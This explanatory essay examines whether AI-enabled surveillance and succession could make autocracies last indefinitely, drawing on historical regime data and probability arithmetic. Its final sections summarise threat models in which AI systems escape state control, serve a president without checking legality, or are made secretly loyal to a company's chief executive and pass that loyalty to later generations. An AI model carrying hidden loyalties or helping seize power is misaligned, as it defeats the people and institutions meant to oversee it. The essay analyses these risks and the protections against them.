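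Where the model runs may matter more than how good it is. A company that hosts a chatbot can read what activists type, and a government may be able to force it to hand over the logs. The foundation offers activists a model inside a "trusted execution environment", a sealed part of a computer whose contents the cloud operator can't read. A simple chatbot can also run entirely on an iPhone, where it works during an internet shutdown and leaves no logs with a company. But the police can still seize the phone, and a government could make it a crime to have an unlicensed model.

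Accounts differ on how quickly activists can make use of a new technology. Dragu and Lupu observe that activists often see its uses before governments do, but that governments bring far more resources once they catch up. Cevallos, who helps run an AI programme for activists, says activists often need a year or more after a technology becomes widely available to get the resources to counter its misuse. Both can be true, because teenagers pick up a chat app immediately while human rights groups wait for grants. An early lead helps only if the movement can win before the lead disappears, and while Nepal's protesters needed two days, most movements need months or years.

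### Being visible to allies but not to the police

In the models of Granovetter and Kuran, people join a revolt when they believe enough others will. An opposition therefore has to let its members know how many they are without revealing their identities to the state. A ruler who uses opinion polls has the reverse problem, because he has to keep the results from the public.

AI personas make it harder for opposition groups to grow without admitting informants. If 2 percent of applicants are AI informants and nobody can tell which, a group of ten has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one, a group of 50 has a 64 percent chance, and a group of 200 has a 98 percent chance. Friends who know each other in person can keep informants out, but such a small group can't show a city that thousands of people are ready to march.

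PRIO notes that a post in China can spread widely within hours, before the censors act, and that people can infer from its deletion that something important has happened. But posting under a real name is risky, and anonymity protects writers less now that LLMs can sometimes identify an author from a short text.

An app could instead collect anonymous pledges to protest and publish only the total. But a government could add 50,000 false pledges, so that the few real people who turned up would be alone and nobody would trust the next total. The organisers could prevent this by checking everyone's identity, but they would then hold a list of names that the police would want. Nepal's Discord poll had a milder problem with false participation, since many voters appeared as cartoon characters with names like "Ghost" and nobody could be sure how many were Nepali. A crowd in a square is much harder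 to fake, but everyone in it is visible to cameras.

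## Would better-informed autocracies last indefinitely?

In the essay that Truex discusses, Dario Amodei warns that AI-backed repression could be "extremely difficult to reform or overthrow". Truex had worried that the Chinese government had "invented its way out of the problem of revolution". Neither claims that such a government would last forever. For that to follow, five things would all have to be true:

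1. Autocracies end in a limited number of ways.
2. They end in those ways mostly because rulers lack information.
3. AI gives rulers that information, or lets them do without it.
4. AI does not create new ways for an autocracy to end.
5. Pressure from other countries is not enough to bring the autocracy down.

AI clearly supplies some of the information autocrats lack. It is good at finding people the police already know and at exposing doctored statistics, but much worse at predicting crowds or revealing what a general is planning. The other claims depend partly on how autocracies have ended so far.

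### How autocrats and their regimes fall

The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 316 autocratic leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008 by means other than natural death or a constitutional process such as an election. He could establish how 303 of them fell. The last column of the table is a rough judgement and does not come from his data.

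| How the leader fell | Leaders | Share | Would better information have helped him? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regime insiders removed him | 205 | 68% | Often, if he still had people willing to stop the plot |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% | Before the crowd formed, but much less afterwards |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% | A little, since he usually knew about the pressure |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% | Yes, if it exposed the assassin |
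| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% | Only by helping him avoid the conflict |

Popular uprisings like the one against Ceauşescu removed only about one in ten of these leaders. Regime insiders removed most of the others, so watching citizens more closely would not have saved them.

Popular opposition has mattered more in recent decades. *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, by Frantz and Wright, reports that 44 autocratic regimes fell between 2000 and 2017, 10 to protests and 19 to elections. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz argue in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that the Arab Spring was not an anomaly. Frantz and Wright's figures aren't directly comparable with Svolik's, which count leaders rather than regimes, because a regime can outlive its leader.

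In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) define a regime by the rules, often unwritten, that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy. They identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. When a leader fell, the regime survived about half the time. Iran's clerical regime, for example, is now under its third Supreme Leader.

The median regime lasted 14 years. Military regimes and personalist ones, in which one man controls policy and appointments, had a median of 8 years. About 13 percent of military regimes fell in any given year, compared with about 2 percent of monarchies.

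A country can also stay autocratic when one regime replaces another. More than half of the regime breakdowns that Geddes and colleagues studied led to another autocracy, as when Iran's clerics replaced the Shah. Unbroken stretches of autocracy had a median length of 23 or 28 years, depending on which definition of democracy they used.

AI might help autocracy persist in a country even if it doesn't keep any particular regime in power. PRIO points out that a facial-recognition network connected to national identity records is hard to remove, whoever is in power. A general who overthrew a ruler could use the same network.

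How a regime falls also affects what comes next. Fewer than one in five breakdowns by force, such as coups and uprisings, led to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of the others, which were mostly election losses and rule changes made by insiders. If AI helped rulers avoid elections they would lose but left them exposed to coups, a larger share of the remaining breakdowns would replace one autocrat with another.

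### Which of these endings depend on information?

AI may help a ruler uncover coup plots, which depend on secrecy, but Svolik's explanation of coups makes its overall effect harder to predict. In his account, a ruler is always tempted to take power from his allies, and their only real defence is the threat to remove him. Bodies such as a politburo can calm both sides by meeting regularly under fixed rules, which lets the allies see whether the ruler is keeping to their bargain.

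An AI system that reports only to the ruler gives him more information about his allies without giving them more about him. This might help him discover their plots, or it might prompt them to move against him before the system is finished.

A ruler who gets through this period may become what Svolik calls an established autocrat, whose allies can no longer threaten him. Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi all reached this position, but Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign army removed Saddam and an uprising removed Qaddafi. Concentrating power this way also ties the regime to one man. In the data from Geddes and colleagues, personalist regimes fail at about the same rate as their leaders. Protecting a ruler from his allies may therefore lengthen his reign but leave nobody able to continue the regime after him.

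The evidence on uprisings is mixed. An analysis quoted in Democracy Digest finds that autocracies that use digital repression face a lower risk of protests than those that don't, but PRIO cites the China Dissent Monitor's finding that recorded dissent in China has continued to rise. Both can be true, because dissent might have risen faster without digital repression. Neither finding shows how much longer a regime lasts under digital repression.

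Wars depend partly on information. Egorov and Sonin's *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* compares that invasion to Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Saddam's invasion of Kuwait, as disastrous decisions of a kind that typically involves a miscalculation by the leader. A good AI forecast could correct the miscalculation, but only if the ruler asked for one and was willing to believe it.

Economic failure depends on information even less. In *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (2020), Knutsen, Djuve and Wig studied more than 2,000 regimes, including democracies, and found that low income and slow or negative growth predict breakdown. Better data can help a government waste less, but a ruler who depends on oil can know exactly how far the price has fallen and still be unable to pay his army.

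Accurate secret polls might have saved some of the 19 regimes that lost power through elections, because their rulers could have cancelled any vote they were going to lose. But as the model by Gehlbach and colleagues showed, winning an election deters a ruler's opponents only if they think he could have lost it. If opponents noticed that he held elections only when he was popular, they would infer from a cancelled election that he was unpopular.

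### Small risks over long periods

Suppose a regime has a 4 percent chance of collapsing each year. Its chance of surviving two years is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92 percent, and its chance of surviving 17 years is almost exactly a half. For a yearly risk r, the median life is ln 2 / −ln(1 − r) years, so the 14-year median in the data corresponds to a yearly risk of a little under 5 percent.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Median life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
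| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 17 years | 2% | Practically zero |
| 2% (half the risk removed) | 34 years | 13% | Practically zero |
| 0.4% (nine-tenths removed) | 173 years | 67% | 2% |
| 0.07% (about 98% removed) | About 1,000 years | 93% | 50% |

A regime that removed nine-tenths of its risk of falling would probably outlast the grandchildren of the people living under it, so they might reasonably call it permanent. But it would still have only a 2 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years. Over such a long period, its survival depends almost entirely on the small risks that remain.

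Svolik's figures allow a rough estimate of how much longer autocracies might last if AI prevented some of the causes of their fall. Suppose the 4 percent yearly risk of a regime ending is divided among causes in the same proportions as the falls of his 303 leaders. If AI prevented every uprising and every resignation under public pressure, the yearly risk would fall only to 3.2 percent, and the median regime would last 21 years instead of 17. If AI prevented everything except foreign intervention, the risk would be about 0.2 percent. The median regime would then last roughly 330 years, and a regime would have a 12 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years. These proportions describe leaders, so they are only a loose guide to regimes.

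The risk isn't constant either. Knutsen and colleagues find that breakdowns have come in cycles over the past two centuries. Suppose a century contains 95 quiet years with a 0.1 percent risk of breakdown a year and 5 dangerous years with a 6 percent risk a year. The regime has a 67 percent chance of surviving the century. If AI removed all the risk in the quiet years, that chance would rise only to 73 percent. Current systems may achieve something close to this, since facial recognition in China reduced ordinary local unrest but didn't prevent the nationwide protests of 2022.

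### Can AI solve succession?

The economist Bryan Caplan takes seriously the possibility that totalitarian regimes, which try to control nearly every part of life, could be permanent. In extracts from his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", published on Econlib (2005), he asks whether past ones were short-lived by nature or by luck. Hitler's ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began moving towards a market economy under Deng Xiaoping after Mao died. *Stable totalitarianism* lists similar causes, including war, resistance and failed succession plans.

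Caplan concludes that a regime's long-term survival depends mainly on succession, and simple arithmetic supports this. If each ruler reigns for 25 years, a regime needs about 40 successful handovers to last 1,000 years. If each handover has a 90 percent chance of success, the chance that all 40 succeed is about 1.5 percent. To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, the regime would need each handover to have about a 98.3 percent chance of success.

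Information about possible heirs gives an autocrat only limited control over his succession. Mao had good reason to doubt Deng and purged him twice, but Deng still came to power after Mao's death. A loyal heir may also change his mind after twenty years in office, and no test could reveal this beforehand because he doesn't yet know it himself.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could avoid the problem by preserving the aims. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the mental work that people can. They suggest that a ruler or institution could store a detailed record of its aims, perhaps as an AI system or even a digital copy of a human mind. AI systems would then run the institution according to those aims. Unlike a human heir, a digital system can be copied exactly, so its operators could keep many copies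 in different places, compare them and restore any that had changed.

Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, and every year the majority corrects the rest. With three copies, the chance that most are corrupted in the same year is about 0.03 percent. With five, it is about 0.001 percent, far below the 0.07 percent needed for an even chance of lasting 1,000 years. But these figures hold only if the copies become corrupted independently. If the original record misdescribed what the ruler wanted, every copy would contain the same mistake, and comparing them would not reveal it.

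Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that it would be technically possible for an AI-backed institution to pursue its aims for millions of years or more, but they don't argue that this is likely. They also assume that developers can make AI systems reliably pursue the chosen aims and that the institution is strong enough to defeat any challenger. Those assumptions rule out a disobedient AI and a stronger foreign rival, two of the main ways an AI-backed autocracy could fall.

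Today's autocrats would also find it difficult to create that institution. A ruler who names a crown prince gives his ministers someone to rally around while he is still alive, and an AI heir would raise a similar problem. If it took over when the ruler became too ill to govern, whoever controlled the decision that he was too ill could depose him. After his death, his generals would have little reason to obey his software unless it already commanded the soldiers. An AI heir would therefore probably work only for a ruler who had already replaced most of his human enforcers.

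Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could lead to societies that remain stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, he lists this claim among the weakest parts of his case and calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-In* later made the argument in much more detail.

In a passage quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and then last for at least another 1,000, though he admits that this involves guesswork. If the chance of such a government emerging were one in five, his estimate would imply a one-in-four chance of it lasting 1,000 years, or a yearly risk of falling of about 0.14 percent. Monarchies rarely fell, but their yearly risk was still more than ten times as high. However, they all had foreign rivals, which a world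 government would lack.

Past failure rates can't rule out permanence if AI could change the rate itself. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that AI reduces a regime's yearly risk of failure to 0.4 percent and a 10 percent chance that it reduces it to 0.01 percent. The regime's overall chance of lasting 1,000 years is then about 11 percent, mostly from the 0.01 percent case. People who agree about every autocracy in history could still disagree about permanence if they differ on whether anything like an AI heir will ever work.

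### New ways to fall

A ruler who relies on AI to run his police and army could fall because the systems stop obeying him, or because the engineers who maintain them turn against him. Suppose AI cuts the regime's existing risk of falling from 4 percent a year to 0.4 percent but adds a 1 percent yearly risk of this kind. The regime's median lifespan would then be about 49 years, compared with 17 without AI and 173 if AI added no new risk.

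Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that autonomous AI is starting to escape state control and that authoritarian states are just as vulnerable as democracies. He compares them to a government that can't stop the wind from blowing pollution across its borders. Veitch argues from legal theory and doesn't estimate how likely a loss of control is. Citizens might gain little if it happened, because a system that no longer obeyed the ruler might still repress them.

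AI could also make citizens' labour unnecessary. Veitch describes current investment in AI as a bet that human labour will lose value. If machines did most of the work, strikes would have little effect, but people without wages would have a new reason to hate the ruler. A ruler with enough income from AI could pay them to stay quiet, as some oil-rich monarchies do. The transition would probably be the most dangerous time for him. Even if he knew exactly how angry people were, he could be vulnerable if they lost their jobs before AI brought in enough money to support them or before robots could replace his soldiers.

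Rivalry among the elite could help or hurt the ruler. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (2026), the political scientist José Kaire argues that a new source of wealth lets a leader bring in new allies and weaken established ones. In China, one of Xi's closest allies leads the commission that oversees science and technology. The state has also supported AI firms that fit Xi's priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. If the owners of the supported firms owe their success to Xi, they could become another base of support for him.

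Kaire says we don't yet know how far this goes. The party officials and generals who are losing influence have a reason to resist, and the new allies may not stay loyal once they control technology that the state can't do without. In earlier research, he estimated that most dictatorships that opened their economies became more repressive, because rulers had to reassure powerful insiders who feared new competitors. AI wealth could have the same effect where the old elite is still strong, making the regime harsher without necessarily making it last longer.

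### Rivals abroad

Caplan thinks foreign countries threaten totalitarian regimes even without invading them. A regime that cuts itself off falls dangerously behind its rivals, but keeping up requires exposing its future leaders to the outside world, where they may lose faith in the system. This is why he considers movement towards world government the great political danger.

AI might weaken this dilemma. If AI systems could study and apply foreign science, fewer of a country's future leaders would need to study or work abroad. But the regime would have to keep improving those systems to match its rivals, and each new version might behave in ways the ruler didn't expect. A regime with no rivals could keep using an old system it trusted.

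Foreign force can remove a ruler while leaving much of his regime in place. In January 2026 a US raid removed Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Kaire writes that his removal might give regime insiders a chance to gain more independence and influence, which means they survived the raid. Judging by Svolik's 16 cases, foreign governments don't often overthrow autocrats. Even so, a yearly risk of 0.2 percent makes 1,000 years of survival unlikely.

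The risk could disappear if one country pulled far enough ahead. Forethought warns that very rapid progress in AI might let the leading country dominate all the others, so that whoever seized power there could in effect control the world. That ruler would have no foreign rivals and could use AI to preserve his aims in the way Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe. It is therefore much more plausible that an autocracy would last indefinitely if it dominated the world than if it were one among many.

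### Elected leaders and companies

The first person to get such tools may not be an autocrat. Forethought argues that leaders of AI companies and elected heads of state could also use advanced AI to seize power.

An elected leader usually learns plenty about public opinion from polls, newspapers and elections. Courts, legislatures and officials who refuse illegal orders restrain him more than ignorance does, and voters get a regular chance to remove him. Better information would therefore change his position less than AI that could replace those officials. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president deploys AI systems throughout the government that put presidential orders first and do little to check whether those orders are legal. Some officials resign in protest, but AI is already replacing them, and the courts, under pressure, allow the deployment to continue.

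Democracies can prepare for this in ways that an autocracy's citizens can't. Forethought recommends training AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, having outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems. A leader might try to remove these protections while taking power, but he could not remove all of them by himself, particularly if an AI supplier had built limits on government use into its technology.

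Countries between democracy and autocracy are probably in more danger. Knutsen and colleagues find that they are especially prone to coups and to regime changes directed by the sitting leader. PRIO argues that AI helps them more than it helps established autocracies, because they can now buy surveillance systems that China took decades to build.

A company may have advanced AI, but it has no police, courts or army. Forethought describes how the company's chief executive might get around this by replacing his staff with obedient AI systems and ordering them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty on, until an army buys systems that have it. The plan fails if the army's tests detect the loyalty or if an employee exposes it before losing his job. The plan would be easier for a company far ahead of everyone else, since outside testers would have weaker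 tools than the company.

Anyone who seized power in a democracy would probably face the greatest danger at the start, because people would be used to voting and officials would not have agreed to serve a dictator. If the risk of losing power were 20 percent a year for the first five years and 0.4 percent a year after that, the regime would have about a 33 percent chance of surviving the first five years and a 22 percent chance of lasting a century. If the risk were 0.4 percent a year from the start, the chance of lasting a century would be 67 percent. Independent courts, a free press and disobedient officials would therefore matter most in the first few years, before the ruler had time to replace them.
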